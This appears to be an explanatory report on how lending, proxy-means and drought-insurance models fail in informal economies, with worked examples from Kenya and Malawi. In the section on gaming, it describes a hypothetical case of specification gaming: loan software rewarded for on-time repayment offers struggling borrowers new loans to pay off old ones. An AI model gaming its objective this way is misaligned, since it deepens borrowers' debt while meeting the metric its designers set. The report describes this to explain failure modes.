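# Failures of credit, farming and logistics AI in informal economies

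## What do these systems need from data, and what does an informal economy supply?

Kenya's government sets health insurance premiums for people without payslips by predicting their income from facts such as what their roof is made of. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, rebuilt the formula and ran it on survey records. Under the formula, one elderly farming couple in Murang'a County, who sometimes skip meals because they lack food, would pay more than two and a half times the correct premium, partly because they own a radio and have a covered toilet.

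Lenders, insurers, farm advisers and delivery companies use systems that include fixed formulas, statistical models, and language models that answer farmers' questions. Most depend on records of what people earned, grew or repaid, but they operate in places where few people keep such records.

### The informal economy

The informal economy is work and trade that produce no payslips, tax records or formal contracts. It includes street vendors and most smallholder farmers and motorcycle-taxi riders. In *Strengthening the Foundations*, Houngbo (2026), the head of the International Labour Organization, put informal employment at 2.1 billion people, nearly 58% of the world's workers, and said the share has been rising slowly. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is nearly nine in ten, according to UN News (2026).

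According to allAfrica, the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics (KNBS) counted 18.1 million people in the informal sector in 2025, including 10.7 million in trade, hotels and restaurants. The Star (2026) puts total employment at 21.6 million, so the informal sector's share is about 84%. KNBS's *2026 Facts and Figures* (2026) lists 3.3 million wage jobs in what the bureau calls the modern sector.

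Two cautions apply. The international figure covers informal jobs, including off-the-books jobs inside registered firms, while the Kenyan one covers people working in the informal sector, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. And the Kenyan total excludes small-scale agriculture. That leaves out the very people whom crop insurers and farm-advice services deal with, so the true share of unrecorded work is almost certainly higher than 84%. (The press also disagrees about job growth. The Star reports 822,100 new jobs in 2025, over 87% of them informal, and allAfrica reports 716,800 in all. But 716,800 is 87.2% of 822,100, so the smaller number is probably the informal part alone.)

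A bank lending to a salaried teacher can check payslips, a tax return and a credit history, but a market trader has none of these. The available data are instead traces that people leave for other reasons, such as mobile-money transfers, airtime purchases, a phone's location or a tin roof visible in a satellite image. Each serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

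Some products depend entirely on proxies. A proxy means test, such as Kenya's premium formula, predicts a household's consumption or income from its housing, assets and members. Index insurance pays when a modelled or measured index, such as rainfall, crosses a threshold, so the insurer doesn't have to visit every plot. This creates basis risk, the chance that the index and the actual loss disagree.

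### A trader applies for a loan

Akinyi, a hypothetical tomato seller in Kisumu, Kenya, asks a phone-based lender for a thirty-day loan of 10,000 shillings, at a fee of 1,000.

The lender's model takes in features, which are recorded inputs such as a borrower's weekly mobile-money inflow and the number of months she has had her phone number. Together these make up *x*. The label, *y*, is the outcome the model learns to predict. It is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if she repays. The model learns from past loans, where the lender knows both *x* and *y*, to turn features into *p*, an estimated probability of default.

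Learning means adjusting the model to make some quantity, the objective, as good as possible. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common objective is to minimise the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily.

The lender still needs a decision threshold, a value of *p* above which it refuses. If Akinyi repays, it gains 1,000 shillings. If she defaults, suppose it loses the full 10,000. Lending pays on average when

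(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > *p* × 10,000,

that is, when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

This calculation does not account for whether the loan helps Akinyi. The lender could add a term for that, but it would need a label recording whether each loan helped the borrower, and the label it gets without extra work is repayment.

The features are also unreliable. Some of the money Akinyi receives on her phone belongs to a savings group she is treasurer of, which makes her income look higher than it is. Her cash sales don't go through the phone, which makes it look lower. The ground truth, meaning the real outcome measured independently of the model, would be her actual takings, and someone would have to sit at her stall and record them.

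### Distribution shift

Write P(*x*, *y*) for how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the version of P(*x*, *y*) that produced the training data and the version the model meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets for the problem, define it in essentially this way. Since

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*),

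the difference can sit in either factor. In covariate shift the mix of inputs, P(*x*), changes while the link from inputs to outcome, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. In concept shift the link itself changes, so the same inputs now mean something else.

Suppose *x* records only whether a trader's inflow is steady or irregular, and the lender spent its first few months in Kisumu lending to everyone to learn who defaults. It found that 80% of applicants were steady, and that 5% of steady traders defaulted, compared with 20% of irregular ones. Because its threshold is 9.1%, it now lends only to steady traders.

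The lender then opens in a lakeside town of fish sellers, whose money comes in bursts. Only 30% of applicants there have steady incomes. This is covariate shift, because the mix of applicants has changed while the default rate within each group has stayed the same.

In Kisumu, wholesalers stop supplying tomatoes on credit. Traders must now pay for stock up front, so they have less left when the loan falls due. Default among steady traders rises to 15% even though their inflows look the same on the phone, which is an example of concept shift.

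| | Steady applicants | Default, steady | Default, irregular | Default if everyone borrowed | Gini of the score | Lender's gain per loan to a steady trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kisumu, training | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% | 0.33 | 450 shillings |
| Lakeside town (covariate shift) | 30% | 5% | 20% | 15.5% | 0.24 | 450 shillings |
| Kisumu, later (concept shift) | 80% | 15% | 20% | 16% | 0.06 | −650 shillings |

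Both changes roughly double the default rate among all applicants, but only concept shift makes the lender lose money on its loans. By the lake, the model still assesses every trader correctly, but it refuses 70% of them instead of 20%, and the harm falls on the people refused.

The Gini coefficient, a standard score in lending, measures how well a model ranks defaulters below repayers, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It drops in both cases, so a falling Gini does not by itself prove that a model has begun to misjudge any borrower.

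Covariate shift looks harmless here because the model had learned both groups well. If the Kisumu data had included only a dozen irregular traders, the 20% figure would have been little better than a guess, and the error would have shown up in the lakeside town. Inputs can also change while the people stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on coughs recorded in hospitals and then used in an app that records coughs on users' own phones.

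Concept shift is the harder of the two to notice. A lender can inspect applications every day but waits thirty days for a label, or a season if the loan is against a harvest. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a test of a detector that monitors only the inputs, in which the link between inputs and labels changed but the inputs did not. Accuracy collapsed, while the detector's readings stayed at their no-shift level. One dataset seemed to be an exception, but the sampling there had slightly changed the inputs. A better detector of the same type would not help, because Kisumu's applicants look identical in the table before and after the wholesalers' decision.

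Analysts who have labels from both settings can divide a loss of accuracy between the two factors. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) does this with DISDE, a method that compares errors on inputs common to both settings. The method does not work where there are no common inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in P(*y* | *x*) is not well defined if some kinds of applicant never occurred in training. A trader who opened her first mobile-money account last week may be such an applicant, with no earlier record of people like her to compare against.

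Many shifts in data do little or no damage. Koh and Sagawa's team chose ten datasets on which a shift clearly hurt performance, but they also describe several they left out because accuracy barely changed, including Yelp reviews across different users and years. Anyone who blames a model's failure on a change in the lender's customers therefore has to show that the change caused the failure, not just that it happened.

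### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table has a column for irregular traders only because the invented lender began by lending to everyone who applied. Most lenders turn some applicants away, so they see repayment only for people who got loans. This is called the selective labels problem.

The gap can be very large. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. The default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 60.8%, if none would have. It would presumably have been above 4.2%, because the bank turned away those it judged most likely to default, but the records alone cannot show how far above. Statisticians have methods, called reject inference, for filling in the missing outcomes, but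 the paper finds that this bank's data do not identify what such a method is supposed to correct.

The American online lender LendingClub refused an even larger share of applications. In the 2012 data that *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses, it rejected 337,277 applications and issued 53,367 loans, 16% of which ended in default. The loan amounts for the two groups aren't quite comparable, because the data record the sum requested for rejected applicants but may record a smaller sum, set by the credit department, for borrowers. Both lenders operate in countries with long-established credit records, and there is no reason to expect the gap to be smaller where such records are missing.

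Selective labels damage the testing of a model as well as its training. Earlier studies, summarised in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a credit model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which presents a scoring system for small businesses in Malaysia, tries to address this by applying its scorecard, built on approved applicants, to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated none of them low-risk, which the paper takes as a sign that it would extend to new kinds of applicant. This is weak evidence, because the check includes no repayment outcomes for the 264 and so shows only that the scorecard broadly agrees with the earlier lending decisions.

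Retraining on approved cases can entrench the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone of that type has the same outcome. Each round of retraining pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because no observed case contradicts it. Similarly, a lender that had stopped lending to Kisumu's irregular traders would never find out if they all became excellent borrowers.

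### Gaming by systems and adaptation by people

Specification gaming is easy to confuse with strategic manipulation. In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. In strategic manipulation, people change their behaviour or data to get a better decision from a system.

Suppose Akinyi's lender lets its software choose whom to offer a loan and when, and rewards it for every loan repaid on time. The software could raise its score by offering struggling borrowers a new loan the day before the old one falls due. Borrowers would use the new loan to repay the old one, which would count as repaid on time even as their debts grew. This could happen without anyone lying or gaming the system, because the designers wanted sound lending but rewarded on-time repayment.

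Now suppose Akinyi hears that inflow counts. Each evening she sends 2,000 shillings to her sister, who sends it straight back, so her weekly inflow rises by 14,000 shillings even though she sells no more tomatoes. The definition of strategic manipulation covers this kind of faking, but it also covers honest adaptation. Her neighbour's decision to take payment by phone instead of in cash fits the definition too, although it makes the neighbour's data more accurate.

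Manipulation causes distribution shift. Inflows rise, which changes P(*x*), and a high inflow no longer indicates brisk trade, which changes P(*y* | *x*). The retraining example comes from performative prediction, the field that studies cases where the data depend on the decision-maker's published model.

### Four causes of failure

Sorting failures by cause is therefore more useful than sorting them by how they look in the data. There are four possible causes.

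1. The world differs from the training data. The model worked where its data came from, and the place, season or year of use is different.
2. The model was weak from the start. It does badly even on fresh cases from the same source as its training data. The Murang'a couple belong here, since their record comes from the survey that supplied the training data. For proxy means tests a usual yardstick is the exclusion error, the share of truly poor households that a test classes as not poor.
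3. The goal was wrong. Predictions may be accurate, but of the wrong thing, as when a lender forecasts repayment perfectly and its borrowers repay by going without food. Specification gaming falls under this heading.
4. People adapted to the rule.

Failures often combine several of these causes. A changed world and a weak model are especially hard to tell apart from outside, because both produce wrong predictions in the field. The model's score on held-out cases from its original source helps distinguish them. If that score was already poor, a changed world cannot be the whole explanation, and if nobody has published the score, the diagnosis remains a guess. Adaptation is easier to recognise when it is known when people learned of the rule, because the features they can easily change start to shift after that point while the others stay the same.

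Some of the best-documented systems are much simpler than what most people now call AI. Malawi's drought policy relied on a crop formula whose settings people had chosen, and Kenya's health premiums come from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Regression learns those weights from examples, so it is a simple form of machine learning, whereas a fixed formula learns nothing. A fixed formula still turns recorded inputs into decisions about people whose true circumstances nobody recorded, and a bad proxy or a changed season will cause errors in it just as in a neural network. Simple systems are also easier for outsiders to check. Lighthouse, for example, could rebuild Kenya's from a survey and a list of variables. But they provide much weaker evidence about specification gaming, because a formula with fixed weights does not search for ways to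 raise its own score.

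## How do lenders score people with no credit record, and where do the scores fail?

Akinyi's invented lender got its labels by lending to everyone and waiting to see who repaid. Real lenders in new markets also start without labels, and few can afford to lend to everyone for long. They have still built a large business. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) cites a World Bank survey in which 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers.

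Their paper is an ethnography, a study based on long observation and conversation. The first author lived in Nairobi from February to November 2025, following four start-ups and people from banks, telecom companies and policy bodies. The team interviewed 30 people, two of them twice. The paper describes in detail how people make credit scores, but its numbers are less reliable because most come from interviewees' memories. Outsiders also can't check them against a loan book, because the start-ups appear under false names.

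### From phone records to features

For each call or text, a phone company records the time, the duration, the nearest tower and an identifier for the other party. Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, turned such records into features in three steps. They listed every event, such as a call or a move to a new tower, with its characteristics. They then counted events by characteristic, for example calls by hour of the day or minutes spoken with each contact. Finally, they summarised each set of counts by its average, spread, trend and regularity, which produced about 5,500 features. Usage that repeats monthly, for instance, might point to a salary. No single feature correlated strongly with default. The strongest correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for age and gender.

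Mobile-money records are richer, but in Kenya most of them belong to Safaricom, the dominant phone company, which runs the payment service M-Pesa. Start-ups work around this with "SMS scraping". M-Pesa texts its users after every transaction, so a loan app with permission to read messages can rebuild the account statement from those texts. A product lead at a bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the rebuilt statement is not fully accurate. Someone also has to decide what the texts mean. One contractor's team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley start-up, and suggested adding "sports betting" and "food" to the client's more generic categories.

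Some lenders also use data about the phone and its owner's habits. In How We Made It In Africa's *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya*, an executive at Tala, an app-based lender, said that people who save contacts under both first and last names repay more often than those who don't. Players of car-racing games apparently also repay more often than players of zombie games. The article gives no figures for either pattern, and the one about games seems unlikely to last once tastes in games change. Björkegren and Grissen chose features with an intuitive link to repayment, partly because they expected those links to last longer.

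The models are often simpler than the data. In *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, Singhal and ElShazly (2026) mapped 448 firms that work on alternative credit scoring. Transaction records were the most common input, and fully automated systems were rare. The systems range from the Grameen Foundation's in Uganda, which applies fixed rules to the ledgers of savings groups, to that of the Zambian lender Eshandi, which automatically approves very small loans when a machine-learning score exceeds 0.9.

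Data scientists in Nairobi usually kept fewer than 20 features in their models, and one dismissed rivals' boasts of using thousands as a "PR exercise". A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank described sorting each feature's values into a few bands, then using logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Such a model is close to a points checklist in which the points are calculated from past loans.

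### The first scorecard

A new lender has no past loans to learn from. Credit bureaus can supply some labels showing who repaid, but their coverage is poor and the labels are crude. By 2020 Kenya's bureaus had listed over 2.6 million people as bad payers, and about 15% of them owed less than two dollars. So banks often begin with an "expert scorecard", in which experienced credit officers award points for traits they associate with repayment. A consultant who had worked on some of the earliest Kenyan models described this to Mwesigwa and colleagues as "guesswork, but expert guesswork".

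Another way to start is to use repayment data from a related product. Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa did this for M-Shwari, a phone-based savings and loan account they launched in 2012. According to *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay, 2015), the bank based its first scorecard on how Safaricom customers had repaid small advances of airtime. Over the first few months, 6.1% of lending went bad. The bank then built a second scorecard using data on M-Shwari's own borrowers. Cook and McKay credit this scorecard with reducing bad loans by "2.0 percent", presumably percentage points.

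The first model at Moonshot, the largest of the four Nairobi start-ups, used little more than the total money flowing through a person's account over six months and a measure of how much the outflows varied. The team thought that somebody who moved 1.5 million shillings would certainly repay a loan of 500. A team member recalled that the repayment rate "must have been something like 20%".

The same person offered two explanations. People with a lot of money passing through their accounts don't much mind the small penalties on a small loan, so they repay when they feel like it. They also borrow from five or six lenders at once and choose whom to pay first. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper reports no test of either. Whatever the reason, the model was weak from the start, because the team had assumed the link between cash flow and repayment instead of learning it from loans. The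 failure did not come from a change between training and use.

Moonshot found this out because it had lent to these people. If it had instead wrongly assumed that heavy cash flow meant high risk, it would have rejected them and had no repayment data to reveal the mistake, a problem known as selective labels.

Some lenders therefore make loans that they expect to lose money on. Tala's executive said the company had lent to people it knew would not repay, so as to understand their behaviour. The cost is easy to work out for Akinyi's lender, which gains 1,000 shillings from a repaid loan of 10,000 and loses 10,000 on a default. If a quarter of applicants would default, each loan made at random costs it

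0.25 × 10,000 − 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,750 shillings

on average, or 1.75 million for a thousand loans. With loans of 500 shillings at the same proportional fee, a thousand trials cost only 87,500. That is a strong reason to keep trial loans small, but the labels they produce are about small loans. If Moonshot's explanation is right, a wealthy trader who ignores a debt of 500 shillings might well take one of 50,000 seriously.

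### New borrowers and returning ones

Once a lender has some repayment history, it usually uses two kinds of model. An application model scores people who have never borrowed from it, and a behavioural model scores existing customers on how they handled earlier loans. Moonshot had at least 15 models, most of them behavioural. A bank data scientist considered a Gini of 0.3 or more decent for an application model, because there is so little data, and 0.6 good for a behavioural model.

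A bank product lead told Mwesigwa and colleagues that application scorecards in the Kenyan mass market lead to default rates of 20% to 30%. Borrowers who repay tend to keep repaying and borrow again, so the lender uses them to cover the losses on new borrowers. The product lead thought a better scorecard might reduce new-borrower defaults to 15% or 10%, but no lower. The Kenyan figures are one practitioner's estimate, but the same pattern exists elsewhere. NextBillion, a website about business and development, mentions a Mexican study in which first-time borrowers were 45% more likely to default than repeat borrowers.

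Moonshot also began adjusting loan limits for risk instead of only approving or rejecting applicants. If two applicants both seem able to repay 20,000 shillings but one seems less likely to do so, that applicant starts with a smaller limit and can work up to the full amount. This lets the lender learn something about the riskier applicant while risking less money, but it also gives borrowers a reason to game the system to raise their limits.

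All this makes a lender's overall default rate a poor guide to its scoring of strangers. By the end of 2014 M-Shwari had made 20.6 million loans to 2.8 million borrowers, so only about one loan in seven was somebody's first. Imagine a lender with that mix, where 25% of first loans and 4% of repeat loans default. Its overall default rate is

(1/7) × 25% + (6/7) × 4% = 7%,

and it can truthfully advertise 93% repayment. Tala did report 93%, while approving 60% of those who downloaded its app, but the article does not separate new borrowers from old. The same arithmetic affects M-Shwari. Cook and McKay give a later bad-loan figure of 2.2%, and some of the fall from 6.1% would have happened with no improvement in scoring, simply because good customers stayed.

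### How well do phone data rank borrowers?

Researchers usually report ranking ability as the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correctly flagged defaulters against wrongly flagged repayers. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half. The Gini coefficient is the same quantity on another scale:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1.

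In the best-known early study, Björkegren and Grissen tried to predict which customers of a South American phone company would fail to pay their bills. The company had moved 7,068 prepaid customers to monthly billing, which gave each about 30 dollars of credit a month, and 11% defaulted. Using only records from before the switch, the researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The fifth of customers with the highest predicted risk defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth with the lowest.

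That ratio sounds more impressive than the Gini behind it, which was 0.24 (an AUC of 0.62). It came from Björkegren and Grissen's most cautious model, which compared only people who had switched in the same week. A standard random forest reached an AUC of 0.71 and a logistic regression 0.76, but when the researchers trained the models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, those figures fell to 0.63 and 0.60, while the cautious model scored 0.64. The standard models had apparently picked up the effects of shocks that hit everyone in a particular week. The researchers call this a rough check because they had only one later period to test on.

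The result also comes from phone bills. The company could cut off a non-payer's line, and it had picked customers who used their phones more than average, so the result may not apply to a market trader with an unsecured cash loan.

A later and much larger study, *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024), examined credit cards that a Mexican company issued through a delivery app. None of the applicants had enough history for a conventional score. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 80% of a sample of 123,042 cardholders. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, with each correcting the errors of those before it. On the remaining 20%, the model had an AUC of 0.752, equivalent to a Gini of 0.50.

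The researchers then removed each type of data in turn to see how far the AUC fell. It fell by 0.044 without basic facts about the device and email provider, by 0.028 without the record of delivery orders, and by only 0.009 without a commercial score based on mobile-phone records. This suggests that phone records add little once a lender has a good record of what people buy. They may still be useful, since other features may carry the same information and the researchers had only a bought-in score, not the call records themselves. The purchase record also has to be long, as the AUC was 0.777 for the fifth of customers with the most orders but 0.707 for those with two or fewer.

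*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026), the forthcoming journal version, adds a model that predicts profit instead of default. The two models produced about the same profit, so default was a reasonable label for commercial purposes, at least for this lender.

The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, noted in *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion* that people in the industry doubted whether any model based on call records could beat one based on past repayment. Björkegren and Grissen's models beat the credit bureau's data, but most of the customers they studied had thin bureau files, and models based on those files had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. The doubters are probably right where lenders have good repayment records, but phone data are most useful where those records are missing.

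The Mexican cardholders were 25 years old on average and all had a delivery app, so they don't represent tomato sellers in Kisumu well. There is even less public evidence from Africa. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) wanted to compare how a model treats different groups in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They found no public African dataset that had default labels and also recorded enough about gender, education and residence, so they predicted who owns a bank account instead. Their AUC of 0.869 measures how well the model predicts account ownership and is not evidence about repayment.

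In one study, researchers predicted whether people owned an account by adding a machine-learning correction to a logistic regression. They measured how much each prediction relied on the correction, which is harder to explain to a refused applicant than the regression. Rural people were in the hard-to-explain group more often than urban people, by 18 percentage points, and people with at most primary schooling were in it more often than the better educated, by 32 points. Some of this may come from the measure itself, because any correction looks larger relative to a low predicted chance of owning an account, and rural and less-schooled people are likely to have low predictions.

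Gender showed almost no gap on that measure, but it can matter in other ways. Smith (2025), in *The Gendered Algorithm*, an Oxford thesis with a Kenyan case study, concludes that developers who ignore gender can favour financial and digital habits more typical of men. The Mexican data support part of this. When Chioda and colleagues trained separate models for men and women, the women's model approved 12.3% of the women whom a shared model would have refused, and refused 4.0% of those it would have approved. The AUC fell from 0.752 to 0.750, and the default rate among approved borrowers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. The shared model already included gender as a feature, but this did not lead to the same decisions as training separate models.

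### Whose record is it?

The records behind a credit score are tied to a phone number or handset rather than to a person, and phone companies reissue numbers after a period of disuse. An engineering manager at a large telecom told Mwesigwa and colleagues that most lenders identify borrowers by number and often fail to track changes in ownership, even though a number may have had six or seven owners. Someone who buys a recycled SIM card can inherit the previous owner's unpaid loan and sometimes a blacklisting at the credit bureau.

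Suppose Akinyi buys such a card. Her lender now holds one record that combines her mobile-money inflows with a stranger's default, and it will probably refuse her a loan. If the merged record goes into the training data, it also pushes the model towards treating inflows like hers as a sign of default, which hurts other traders. No trader's behaviour has changed, so this is neither covariate shift nor concept shift. Collecting more phone data won't fix the problem if the new data arrive under the same recycled numbers.

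Tying each record to a national identity number helps. M-Shwari's bank checked its customers against the government's population register and matched 96% of accounts. But this check confirms who holds the phone number today, so the lender must still verify that the older calls, payments and debts under that number belong to the same person.

Lenders face the reverse problem when several people share one phone. Moonshot gives each handset an identifier so that it can see who else is borrowing on it. The company treats an application as suspicious if the phone has produced 20 applications in ten days under four different numbers. That pattern could come from a fraudster, but it could also come from a family or a group of neighbours with one working smartphone between them. Phone sharing is common in rural Kenya and among poorer people in the cities, whom these lenders say they want to reach.

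The ethnography does not report how many honest borrowers either error affects. Moonshot could estimate the number affected by the shared-phone error by lending small sums to some of the people it flags.

### Does a high Gini mean few defaults?

A scorecard's Gini measures only how well it ranks people by risk. The default rate also depends on how many applicants would default and how many applicants the lender approves. One experienced product lead complained to Mwesigwa and colleagues about scorecards with reported Ginis of 0.80 to 0.85 that then produced default rates of 15% to 30%. The researchers comment that Ginis this high should typically lead to defaults of 3% to 6%, and that the true Gini must have been far lower, at most 0.2 or 0.25. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they can't infer the Gini from the default rate alone.

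Suppose 25% of applicants would default and the lender approves the 80% with the safest scores. If the scores rank applicants perfectly (a Gini of 1), the 20 refused out of every 100 would all have defaulted. That leaves 5 defaulters among 80 borrowers, or 6.25%, so no scorecard can get defaults down to 6% under these conditions.

For an imperfect scorecard the answer depends on how the scores are spread. Take a risk score that is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, with an average of 0 among repayers and *d* among defaulters. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. Then

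AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

and a Gini of 0.8, which is an AUC of 0.9, requires *d* = 1.81. The lender approves everyone with a score below *t*, where

0.75 Φ(*t*) + 0.25 Φ(*t* − *d*) = 0.80.

The solution is *t* = 1.53. Approved defaulters make up 0.25 × Φ(−0.28), or 9.7%, of all applicants. Dividing by the 80% approved gives a default rate of about 12%. The other rows below come from the same calculation.

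| Applicants who would default | Share approved | Gini | Default among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 0.3 | 21% |
| 25% | 80% | 0.8 | 12% |
| 25% | 80% | 1.0 | 6.25% |
| 25% | 62% | 0.8 | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.8 | 3% |
| 35% | 80% | 0.8 | 22% |

The default rate runs from 3% to 22%, even though the Gini is 0.8 throughout. A rate of 3% to 6% is right for a lender whose applicants are mostly safe or who rejects many of them, and a rate of 22% doesn't prove that the Gini was exaggerated. A good Gini also doesn't guarantee a profit. Akinyi's lender breaks even at 9.1% defaults, so in the second row it loses about 340 shillings per loan, even though its score ranks borrowers better than any score in the phone-based studies.

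There is still good reason to doubt the product lead's scorecards. Their Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 is equivalent to an AUC of 0.90 to 0.925. Chioda and colleagues put the typical AUC at 0.66 to 0.88, even in places like the United States, where models often include conventional credit scores. An AUC above 0.9 for new Kenyan borrowers would be very surprising. Perhaps the developers tested the scorecards on returning customers, or on the same loans they had used for training. Checking this would require knowing which borrowers were in the test, which can't be worked out from the default rate alone.

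### What would refused applicants have done?

The calculation used the share of all applicants who would default. Ordinary lenders can't observe this share because they see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approve, a problem called selective labels. A lender can measure the share directly by approving applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that did this with small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went at least three months overdue, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random.

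A little algebra gives a rough idea of the people it normally refused. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If *r* is the bad rate among the rest, then at 20% acceptance

0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × *r* = 66%,

so *r* is about 73%, and at 40% acceptance it is 84%. (This assumes that the random sample and the normal loans came from a similar pool of applicants.) Monedo was right about most of the people it turned away. But somewhere between one in six and just over one in four of them would have repaid, and its ordinary records contained no trace of this.

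The random loans also show that testing a scorecard only on approved borrowers can be very misleading. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a scorecard's AUC from approved loans alone, their estimate was typically off by 0.12, or about 0.25 on the Gini scale. That is nearly as large as the gap between what Nairobi's data scientists call a decent application model and a good behavioural one. The effect on predicted losses was even larger in a simulation, where a test on approved loans put the default rate among accepted borrowers at 1.4%, but the actual rate on new applications was about 21%.

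Lenders with no loans granted at random can still evaluate their scorecards more accurately by including the applicants they refused. The researchers used existing scores to estimate how likely each refused applicant was to default, used these estimates to fill in the missing outcomes repeatedly, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical AUC error to 0.01. Building a better scorecard was harder. Their best training method lowered the bad rate among accepted borrowers from 23.9% to 22.1%, while a common shortcut, labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter, raised it to 31.4%. The researchers could tell which methods worked only because they had the 1,967 random loans to check against.

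The company in the Mexican study had approved about one in five of the applicants without credit scores, using its own simple rules, so the AUC of 0.752 describes only people who had passed that screen. Björkegren and Grissen had a less tightly screened sample because the phone company in their study chose customers permissively to learn about different kinds, but they never obtained its exact selection rule.

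M-Shwari's bank ran an experiment, nicknamed Toboa, on people its scorecard would have rejected. As a group they were twice as risky as other customers, so the scorecard had been right on average. But Cook and McKay report that closer analysis with additional indicators identified a creditworthy subset. In December 2014, the bank introduced a new scorecard that could give credit limits to another million people.

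## Why did Malawi's drought insurance fail to register a drought?

A drought insurer has to wait for a drought to test its model, whereas M-Shwari's bank could test its scorecard by lending to people it would normally have refused. In Malawi, a drought came in the 2015/16 growing season, the first that the government had insured with African Risk Capacity (ARC).

The African Union set up ARC in 2012 to help governments prepare for extreme weather, and ARC's insurance company sells policies mainly to governments. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid.

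### How rainfall becomes a payout

Farmers can't raise the payout on an index policy by neglecting their crops, because they don't control the index. The drawback is basis risk, which is a mismatch between the index and the actual loss. Malawi had already had this problem with an earlier four-year scheme that used a national average of drought conditions. The scheme never paid out despite droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country to offset them in the average.

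ARC calculates its index with a program called Africa RiskView, in five steps.

1. It takes satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period.
2. It assumes that farmers' maize starts growing once 20 mm of rain has fallen within ten days.
3. It keeps a running account of water in the soil, which can carry up to 50 mm of surplus into the next ten days. It compares this supply with what a reference crop needs at each stage of growth. The result is the water requirements satisfaction index, roughly the share of the crop's water needs that the season met.
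4. It compares each district's index with the median of the previous five seasons, and counts only districts that fall below it.
5. It uses fixed data on how vulnerable people are to estimate how many the shortfall affects, and multiplies that number by a cost of helping each person.

The default cost for Malawi was $42 a person, according to Bavandi (2017), in *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView*, a World Bank study. If *C* is the total modelled cost in millions of dollars, Malawi's policy paid about

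0.27 × (*C* − 58.58),

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 30. The threshold of $58.58 million corresponds to about 1.39 million people, and the payout reached its maximum at about 4 million.

Insurers call such a model parametric because the payout depends on preset parameters instead of assessed losses. ARC and Malawian experts chose Africa RiskView's crop, soil properties and sowing rule without using machine learning.

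### The 2015/16 season

By the end of December 2015, some young maize was wilting, according to a Malawian bulletin on WAMIS (2016), a website for farm weather reports. In January, FEWS NET (2016), a famine early-warning network, reported permanent wilting in central and southern districts. The president declared a national emergency in April. In May, a committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people in 24 of the country's 28 districts would need food aid.

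Africa RiskView estimated that the drought had affected 20,594 people, all in two central districts, Lilongwe and Dedza, whereas the committee's fieldwork found the south worst affected. At $42 each, helping 20,594 people would cost about $865,000, or 1.5% of the threshold, so the policy paid nothing.

After investigating, African Risk Capacity (2016) reported in a press release on 14 November that the model had performed as expected with its original settings, and that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's ground measurements. But household surveys it ran with researchers from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources showed that farmers had switched to maize that matures in 90 days, while the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days. According to Reeves, 60% of the maize planted was the short-season type.

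Correcting this raised the estimate to about 2 million people. ARC issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million, which arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive the money in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August.

As a rough check, the payout formula implies that a payout of $8.1 million corresponds to a modelled cost of $88.6 million for 2.1 million people. If the model had matched the committee's figure of 6.5 million people, the cost would have been $273 million and Malawi would have received the full $30 million. Correcting the model's maize assumption therefore produced only about a quarter of the full payout.

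### How one dry spell spares one crop and ruins another

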